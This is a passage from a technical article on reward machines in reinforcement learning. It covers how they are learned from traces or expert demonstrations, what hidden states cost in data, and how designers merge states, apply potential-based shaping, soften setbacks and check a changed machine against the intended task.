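*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2023) describes this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, because the agent sees the environment state, the events and the reward, but not the machine state. The best action can therefore depend on the whole history.

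Their method learns the combined system directly. It first estimates the environment's transition probabilities from random actions. It then guesses an upper limit on the number of machine states and starts with one copy of the environment for each state. The Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for models with hidden states, repeatedly adjusts the combined system's probabilities to make the observations more likely. Finally, the method extracts the machine from the result. If the guess was too high, some machine states appear twice, and the duplicates are easy to recognize.

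### The smallest machine that fits

A more common approach is to look for the smallest machine that would have produced the observed rewards. The program starts with one machine state and adds another whenever no machine of the current size fits.

For example, suppose an agent should fetch coffee and bring it to the office, and each trace begins in the machine's initial state, state 1:

| Events | Rewards | Conclusion |
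|---|---|---|
| office | 0 | Going to the office in state 1 earns nothing |
| coffee, office | 0, 1 | Coffee moves the machine to a new state, state 2 |
| coffee, office, office | 0, 1, 0 | Delivery returns the machine to state 1 |
| office, office | 0, 0 | The office leaves state 1 unchanged |
| coffee, coffee, office | 0, 0, 1 | More coffee leaves state 2 unchanged |

A machine with one state can't fit the first two traces, because "office" would always earn the same reward. With two states, eight transition tables fit those two traces. Each of the other three traces halves the number, until only the correct table is left.

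This conclusion assumes that the machine has only two states. A larger machine that stops giving rewards after the third delivery would also fit all five traces. No finite set of traces can rule out every larger machine, so the learner needs either an upper limit on the number of states or a preference for small machines.

That preference can remove a necessary part of the task. Parac and colleagues give the example of a building where the agent always passes the coffee machine on the way to the office, so the smallest reward machine requires only a visit to the office. Leaving out the coffee machine is harmless in that building, but wrong in one where the office has another entrance.

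### What an expert's behaviour reveals

Sometimes the learner can't see the rewards either, but can watch an expert that does the task well. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies what such a learner can find out. The expert maximizes discounted reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so it chooses better actions more often but not always. The learner sees the environment states, the events and the probabilities of the expert's actions.

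If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different event histories, those histories must lead the machine to different states. In the patrol task, for example, an expert in the same cell heads for B after visiting A, but for C after visiting A and B. The program collects all such pairs of histories. It then uses a SAT solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions) to find the smallest machine that reaches different states for the two histories in each pair. Finally, it computes rewards that would explain the expert's behaviour.

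The learner can only identify the machine up to *policy equivalence*. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if they lead the expert to act in the same way after every possible history. Shehab and colleagues proved that histories of length

O·Q_max²

are always enough to find a machine in the right class, where Q_max is an upper limit on the number of machine states. To see why, imagine running the environment, the true machine and a candidate machine side by side. Together they have at most O·Q_max² combined states, so any longer history must return to a combined state it has already visited. Cutting out this loop doesn't change where the two machines end up. If two long histories show that a candidate is wrong, two shorter ones do so as well.

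In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. For a four-room patrol on a 4 × 4 grid, the formula gives 16 · 4² = 256, but histories of length 6 identified the machine, apart from the names of its states. In another version, a hallway joined the rooms and the grid had only nine cells. The formula's value fell to 144, but the experiment used histories of length 9, because the expert had to pass through the hallway between rooms and so took five events instead of three to get from the start to the last machine state. The difficulty depended more on the distances in the combined system than on the number of states.

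Policy-equivalent reward machines can differ in important ways. In one task, a robot must stack blocks in two arrangements in order and avoid a bad arrangement. Once it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but if it makes the bad arrangement, it receives nothing from then on. Its actions no longer affect its reward in either case, so it acts completely at random. The program found a machine with three states instead of the true four, because the robot's behaviour is the same after permanent success and permanent failure.

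With a finite number of demonstrations, the learner has to estimate the action probabilities, so it will wrongly separate some pairs of histories. Shehab and colleagues therefore let the solver violate a few of the resulting conditions. In a test with a million trajectories of a simulated robot arm, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the pairs were wrong, but the solver found the same machines as it did without these errors. When applied to 200 short recordings of thirsty mice in a maze, the method found a two-state machine, consistent with mice that first look for water and then explore or go home.

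### Learning the events as well

The follow-up paper *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the events from the data. The learner sees only the environment states and the expert's action probabilities, and has to find both the machine and the labelling function, which assigns cells to events. Histories of length O·Q_max² are still sufficient.

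The amount of data is a bigger problem. In the 16-cell patrol, histories up to length 9 were enough to recover the machine and the four rooms. But there were 382,000 such histories, and 414 million pairs of them in which the expert acted differently after one history than after the other. These pairs took up about 25 gigabytes.

The paper's program reduces this by choosing which histories to ask the expert about. Given a set of candidate machines, it looks for two histories that lead to the same machine state in about half of the candidates and to different states in the other half. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the candidates in which they lead to the same state must be wrong. If the expert acts the same way after both, the program can't rule out any candidates, because different machine states can share a policy.

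In the patrol task, histories of length 6 left 1,152 candidates. Of these, 36 represent the correct answer and differ only in the names of machine states and events, so halving the candidates five times would be enough. With up to 250 chosen queries at each further length, the program reached the correct answer by length 13 in 97% of 30 trials. Random queries left 378 candidates on average. The chosen queries also cut the memory for pairs to about 0.15 gigabytes and the running time from about two hours to one.

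The method assumes the learner can ask for the expert's exact action probabilities after any history. Shehab and colleagues describe it as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution.

### The cost of hidden states

The most general theory of learning hidden automata concerns regular decision processes, in which a hidden automaton affects the environment's transitions as well as the rewards. For example, a car may be more likely to skid if it rained earlier. According to Bourel and colleagues, Ronca and De Giacomo's *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) gave the first algorithm that learns such a process by interacting with it and needs only a polynomial number of samples. They add that its sample bound is prohibitively large. RegORL, a later algorithm by Cipollone and colleagues, needs close to the optimal number of samples but learns from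 previously collected data. Neither result gives a regret bound for reward machines.

A machine's hidden states take more data to learn when they are hard to reach or hard to tell apart. The test that Shehab and colleagues use for demonstrations lets us roughly estimate how much. With four actions and an accepted error of 0.001, the test needs about 82/d² visits to the same cell after each of two histories, where d is the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's action probabilities after the two histories. If the expert goes right 90% of the time after one history and 40% after the other, and left otherwise, then d = 1 and the test needs about 82 visits after each history. If the figures are 55% and 50%, then d = 0.1 and it needs about 8,200.

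The number of trajectories also depends on how often the rarer history occurs:

| Difference d | In half of all trajectories | In 1 of 100 | In 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 8,200 | 82,000 |
| 0.1 | 16,400 | 819,000 | 8.2 million |

The effects of the two properties multiply. Halving the difference between two states quadruples the data needed, and halving the chance of reaching the rarer one doubles it.

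Chains with resets have states that are hard to reach. In the chain of ten right events with p = 0.5, only one attempt in 1,024 gets to the last state. An agent that can see the machine state and has some control over the events can at least try to get there. If the machine state is hidden, the agent doesn't know that the last state exists until an unusual reward reveals it.

When a reward machine is a long cycle with a single reward, its states are hard to tell apart. The machine doesn't affect how the environment changes, so a learner without an expert can tell the states apart only by their rewards. In the patrol that rewards every tenth lap, the start of the first lap and the start of the second lead to the same rewards for the next nine laps, or about 144 steps. A learner that leaves the route before then can't tell them apart, even though it would have no trouble if it could see the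 machine state.

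## Changing the machine to make the task easier to learn

A designer who expects a task to take too long to learn can change the reward machine before training. Some changes leave the best policy unchanged, but others replace the task with an easier one, and the designer then has to check that it still leads to the intended behaviour.

### Merging equivalent machine states

Two machine states are equivalent if every possible sequence of labels produces the same rewards starting from either one. Merging them changes neither the reward for any behaviour nor the best policy.

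Suppose a designer reuses the 40-state machine for the ten-lap patrol in a task that pays 1 after every lap, and forgets to remove the lap counter. A short procedure finds the superfluous states:

1. Put machine states in the same group if they output the same reward for every label. This separates the ten copies of q_D, which pay 1 at corner D, from the other 30 states.
2. Split any group whose members move to different groups on the same label. Corner C takes the ten copies of q_C into the group of q_D, so they leave the group of 30.
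3. Repeat until no group splits, then merge each group into one state.

Four groups remain, q_A to q_D. Merging cuts D× from 168 steps to 24 and reduces the bound for UCRL-RM-L1 (without constants, logarithms or √T) from 8,368 to 1,024. If the machine instead gives a reward only after every tenth lap, the procedure leaves 40 groups of one state each, because each state is a different number of events away from the reward.

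The correct test for merging two states requires equal outputs and equivalent next states. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this test to robot controllers. Merging only states whose rows in the table are identical can miss equivalent states. In the example, the ten copies of q_D lead to ten different copies of q_A, so no two of their rows match. *A Report on Achieving Complete Regular-Expression Matching using Mealy Machines* (2022) gives a three-state cycle in which all the states behave alike, and shows that a published set of merging rules fails to merge any of them.

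### Potential-based shaping

Shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(q), the potential, to each machine state and replaces the reward r for moving from q to q′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(q′) − Φ(q).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such a change keeps the same optimal policies. The reason is visible in the discounted sum over n steps. The potential of each machine state along the way enters once with a plus sign, when the machine arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These terms cancel, so

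Σ γ^t·r′_t = Σ γ^t·r_t + γⁿΦ(q_n) − Φ(q₀).

As n grows, γⁿΦ(q_n) shrinks to zero, so the total for every policy changes by the same amount, −Φ(q₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the task ends, γⁿΦ(q_n) disappears only if the last state has a potential of zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on potentials in finite episodes.

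With long-run average reward, γ is effectively 1 and the potentials cancel exactly around any cycle. The corridor robot earned more by picking up and putting down an item than by delivering it. If Φ is 0 when the robot is empty-handed and 0.3 when it carries an item, picking up earns 0.3, putting down loses 0.3, and delivering earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The pointless loop now earns 0, and a full delivery round earns 1, as it did without any bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the guarantee holds for potentials of this kind, not for reward machines in general.

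### Computing the potential from the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the machine itself as a small decision process in which the agent can choose any label at any time, and solve

v(q) = max over labels σ of [ ν(q, σ) + γ·v(τ(q, σ)) ]

by value iteration. They then set Φ(q) = −v(q). Take the coffee task, with three machine states (no coffee, coffee and finished) and γ = 0.9. Delivering coffee earns 1 and ends the task, so v = 1 with coffee. Without coffee the reward is one event further away, so v = 0.9. In the finished state v = 0.

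The theorem holds for the opposite sign as well, and the two choices give very different rewards:

| Transition | Original | Φ = −v | Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Get coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait with coffee | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Deliver coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Step on a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Step on a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |

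Suppose an agent waits twice, gets coffee, waits once more and delivers it. Its discounted total is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 with the original rewards and 1.556 with Φ = −v, which is 0.9 more. If it instead steps on a decoration immediately, its total also rises by 0.9, from 0 to 0.9, so delivery is still worth 0.656 more. But the agent now receives 0.9 for failing, a side effect that Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge. They can't give the failure state a worse potential than the success state, because both end the episode.

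Wiewiora described in 2003 how shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values in Q-learning with a table. Adding Φ(q) to every entry in the shaped learner's table turns its updates into ordinary Q-learning updates with the original rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues started all values at 2 in their grid experiments, so with Φ = −v the shaped learner acts like an ordinary learner that starts at 1.1 without coffee and 1 with coffee. The true values can't exceed 0.9 and 1, so shaping removes most of the initial overestimate that the learner would otherwise have to correct.

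If the starting values were 0, the same potentials would put the estimates below the true values. Any action the agent tried would then look better than the untried ones, so the agent would tend to repeat it. Potentials of the opposite sign would be better in that case.

### Where shaping helped and where it hurt

In the office and Minecraft-like grids, shaping improved Q-learning and CRM, which updates every machine state after each step, but worsened HRM, which trains a sub-policy for each arrow. In the test with several tasks in the world of moving coloured balls, shaping lowered every method's performance. Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that shaping helps in discrete domains but not in continuous ones.

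Toro Icarte and colleagues aren't certain why shaping hurt HRM, but the leftover term may explain it. The sub-policy for getting coffee finishes when the machine changes state, and the new state has a potential of −1 rather than zero. Without shaping, getting coffee on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 to the sub-policy, and never getting it is worth 0. With shaping, the sub-policy also receives 0.09 for every step of waiting, so the two values become 0.94 and 0.90, and the incentive to get coffee shrinks to a tenth of what it was. They found some combinations of bonus and starting values with which shaping slightly helped HRM.

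A potential computed from the machine alone also ignores distance, so an agent without coffee has the same potential beside the coffee machine as at the far end of the building. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) reviews evidence that this kind of detail matters. In one experiment with fast drones, no flights succeeded when rewards were based on straight-line distance to the goal, but 43.75% succeeded when rewards were based on the shortest path.

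When sensors make the machine state uncertain, Parac and colleagues average the potential over the agent's belief about the state. If Φ is 0 without coffee and 1 with it, a sensor report that raises the agent's belief that it has coffee from 0 to 65% gives the agent 0.9 · 0.65 ≈ 0.59. If the belief later falls back to 0, the agent loses 0.65.

### Shaping and the diameter

Shaping changes neither D× nor the restricted diameters, because their definitions don't involve rewards, so the regret bounds of Bourel and colleagues don't change either. UCRL-RM would also behave the same, apart from small differences in its approximate planning. It is given the machine's rewards, and potentials with γ = 1 don't alter the long-run average reward of any policy in any environment in its set of plausible environments.

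However, shaping can change the span H, because it subtracts the potential from the bias. In the corridor patrol, suppose the potential is −0.1 times the number of steps to the pair (q_L, 1), where the agent earns its reward. The agent then earns 0.1 for every step in the right direction, including the step that completes a round, since 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The span falls from 1 to 0, and an agent that looks only one step ahead acts perfectly. A designer who can write down this potential has already solved the task, but a rough map might give a potential that is partly right.

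### Milder setbacks

A designer can reduce the progress lost to a wrong event, without adding any states, by changing which state that event leads to. In the chain of ten events that are each right with probability 0.5, sending the machine back one state instead of to the start cuts the expected time from 2,046 steps to 110.

To derive the lower figure, let p be the probability of a right event and d(k) the expected number of steps to get from k right events to k + 1. One step is always necessary, and with probability 1 − p the agent must first regain the state it lost:

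d(k) = 1 + (1 − p)·[d(k−1) + d(k)], which gives d(k) = [1 + (1 − p)·d(k−1)]/p.

For p = 0.5, the values are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, and they add up to 110. Another option is to add checkpoints, to which the machine returns after a wrong event. With a checkpoint after the fifth event, the agent has to complete two chains of five events, which take 62 steps each.

| Effect of a wrong event | Expected steps |
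|---|---|
| Back to the initial state | 2,046 |
| Back to a checkpoint after the fifth event | 124 |
| Back by one state | 110 |
| Back to the last of the checkpoints after every second event | 30 |

The agent can't influence the events here, so its behaviour can't change. When it can influence them, a milder setback can make carelessness worthwhile. Suppose the agent can produce each event either carefully, which takes two steps and always succeeds, or quickly, which takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.8.

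With full resets, the best policy works quickly for the first three events, when a mistake would undo little progress, and carefully for the other seven. It needs 18.8 steps per reward. With one-step setbacks, the best policy always works quickly. It needs only 16.1 steps per reward but makes about three mistakes along the way. Whether those mistakes are acceptable depends on why the designer asked for ten right events in a row.

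Some failure states have to stay because the task forbids an event. The agent can then use a *shield*, which overrides dangerous actions. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a second policy to be as safe as possible and hands control to it whenever the main policy's next action would carry too much risk of a violation. The event remains forbidden, and the agent commits fewer violations while it is learning.

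### Sub-goals in any order

A reward machine may make the agent follow an order that the task doesn't need. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, remove such restrictions automatically. The designer describes high-level actions by what they require and what they achieve. In their Minecraft-like example, an agent can build an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. A planner finds all partially ordered plans for the goal, and their method combines them into one machine. The machine gives a reward of −1 on each transition until the agent reaches the goal.

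The best policy for this machine is at least as good, from every starting position, as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan, because the larger machine permits everything the smaller one does. This policy also reaches the goal as fast as possible if the high-level description is *goal-adequate*, meaning that the fastest route passes through the events of some plan in a permitted order. For example, a description that leaves out grass isn't goal-adequate in a world where building a rope bridge, which requires grass, is sometimes quicker.

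Varricchione and colleagues tested three tasks on ten maps each, with 10 million training steps per agent. In all three, agents with the permissive machine ended with higher rewards than the typical agent with a single-plan machine, but took longer to reach them. The delay was greatest in the task with the most plans, where the agent could collect either gold or a gem. On one map for this task, the permissive agent and an agent whose only plan was to collect the gem both finished in 60 steps. An agent that had to build a rope bridge to the gold took 63 steps, and one that had to build an iron bridge never learned to finish. A designer who happens to pick the gem plan therefore loses nothing on that map, but the best plan can differ from one starting position to another.

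Merging equivalent states in the permissive machine may avoid part of the slower learning. Each state is defined by the whole sequence of achievements, so "wood, then grass" and "grass, then wood" are different states even though the same work remains. Merging reduces the bridge machine from nine states to seven, and the machine for a task with six objects in any order from 1,238 to 64. But the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of high-level actions, so even generating the machine may be impractical.

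Allowing any order can also have effects that the designer didn't expect. Suppose the patrol robot on the 5 × 5 grid earns 1 each time it has visited all four corners, in any order. The machine needs 15 states instead of 4, one for each incomplete set of corners. A lap around the edge takes 16 steps, but a robot that completes a set in corner D can immediately count D again for the next set and walk back through C and B to A, which takes 13 steps per reward. The best policy therefore goes back and forth and never walks along the side between D and A. Corners A and D then go unvisited for 25 steps at a time, compared with 16 in the original patrol.

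### Hierarchies of machines

A long task often contains the same sub-task several times. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) let one machine call another, as a computer program calls a subroutine. When the called machine finishes, control returns to the machine that called it. For example, the machine for making a book calls a machine for paper and a machine for leather, in either order, and then sends the agent to a crafting table.

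Replacing each call with a separate copy of the called machine's intermediate states turns any hierarchy into an equivalent flat machine. The copies must be separate so that each state identifies the current call and where to continue afterward. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that the flat machine's number of states can therefore grow exponentially with the number of levels. For example, suppose the lowest machine requires two events in sequence, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. With ten levels, the hierarchy has 30 states and the flat machine has 1,025.

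The hierarchy makes machines and their policies reusable, but it doesn't make the combined system smaller or reduce D×. The agent still has to keep a record of which calls are in progress, and this record has as many possible values as the flat machine has states.

Reuse made a large difference when agents had to learn the machines from experience. For a two-level task that involves filling a bucket with milk, learning the hierarchy took 1.5 seconds of computation once the machine for the bucket was available, while four methods for learning a flat machine took between 3.2 and 348 seconds. For the book task, learning the hierarchy took at most a few minutes, and none of the four methods learned a useful flat machine. Policies for simpler tasks also helped the agent find examples of harder ones. Without them, an agent using only basic actions in a four-room grid with lava needed 128 times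 as many episodes to collect successful examples of the milk task.

With handwritten machines, the hierarchy didn't speed up policy learning for the milk task, but it did for two longer tasks. The advantage was small where rewards were easy to find or no mistake could end the episode. Like HRM, the method can settle on a suboptimal policy, even though the hierarchy describes exactly the same task.

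### What a reward marks and how often it pays

Designers often try to speed up learning by rewarding the agent more often. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested whether reward frequency is what matters. They combined six neural networks, one without memory, with three exploration settings, which were no bonus and two kinds of novelty bonus. They ran each combination with ten random seeds.

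In their MysteryPath task, an agent has to cross a grid on an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get further each time. Episodes last at most 128 steps. There were four versions of the reward:

- Sparse: 1 for reaching the goal.
- Progress: an additional 0.1 for steps that advance along the path.
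- Distractor: an additional 0.1/128 for returning to cells the agent already knows.
- Penalty: 1 for reaching the goal and −1/128 for each step off the path.

Without an exploration bonus, the networks reached the goal in these shares of test episodes:

| Network | Sparse | Progress | Distractor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0 |
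| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

Frequent rewards helped when they marked progress and hurt when they marked something irrelevant. Each distractor reward was also 128 times smaller than a progress reward, but small size alone can't explain why the distractor did worse than no extra reward at all. A different task, in which the agent had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order, isolates the effect of frequency better. Giving a tenth of the reward for each correct symbol, instead of the full amount at the end, barely changed the success rate of any network.

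The penalty is tiny, but it had the most drastic effect. Ignoring discounting, an agent that leaves the path ten times and then reaches the goal still earns about 0.92. Yet every network learned to stay on known safe cells until time ran out. Adding either exploration bonus prevented this, and RetNet then succeeded in 55% to 57% of episodes. In another task, the penalty applied to every move, so agents couldn't avoid it by staying on safe cells, and learning didn't collapse.

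These agents couldn't see the path and had to learn what to remember. MysteryPath's sparse reward needs a machine with only one state, which gives a reward of 1 at the goal, so everything that is hard to remember is about the environment. An agent that sees both the environment state and the machine state doesn't have to learn what to remember, so the scores are weak evidence of how much a progress reward would help it. UCRL-RM also explores systematically, so a small penalty wouldn't make it settle in a safe corner. The warning is more relevant to learners that explore through random actions, as CRM usually does. Adding a small penalty for wrong corners to the patrol machine could discourage such a learner from approaching corners at all.

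### Checking the new machine against the task

A designer can compare an old and a new machine by running both on the same labels. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) formally defines this kind of parallel combination, whose states are pairs of machine states. A search from the initial pair visits at most as many pairs as the product of the two machines' numbers of states. If both machines give the same reward for every label in every visited pair, they are equivalent. Otherwise, the search finds the shortest history for which their rewards differ.

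The new machine, the chain with one-step setbacks, rewards a history of two right events, one wrong and nine right, but the old machine, the chain with full resets, doesn't. A person can look at such a history and decide whether it deserves a reward.

Shaped machines need a different test, since shaping changes the reward on many transitions. With γ = 1, the designer can set the potential Φ to 0 in the initial state and follow the transitions, adding the new reward minus the old one at each step. The change is pure shaping if each machine state receives the same value along every route. A bonus of 0.3 for picking up an item fails this test if putting the item down returns the machine to its initial state without a penalty, because that state then receives both 0 and 0.3.

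If the change was meant to alter the task, the designer can compute the best policy for the new machine on a rough model of the environment and score it with the old machine:

| Change | Steps per reward, new machine | Same policy, old machine | Best policy for the old machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step setbacks, with quick and careful actions | 16.1 | 41.6 | 18.8 |
| Corners in any order | 13 | 26 | 16 |

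Both changes look like improvements when reward is measured with the new machines. Under the old machines, the same policies earn less than two thirds of the achievable reward. If the old machine describes what the designer wants, one remedy is to train with the milder new machine first, then switch to the old one.

The old machine may also be wrong. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that designers can forget to penalize harmful side effects, and that reward machines don't solve this problem in general. If neither the old machine nor the new one penalizes breaking decorations, comparing them won't reveal the omission, so someone still has to watch what the trained agent does.
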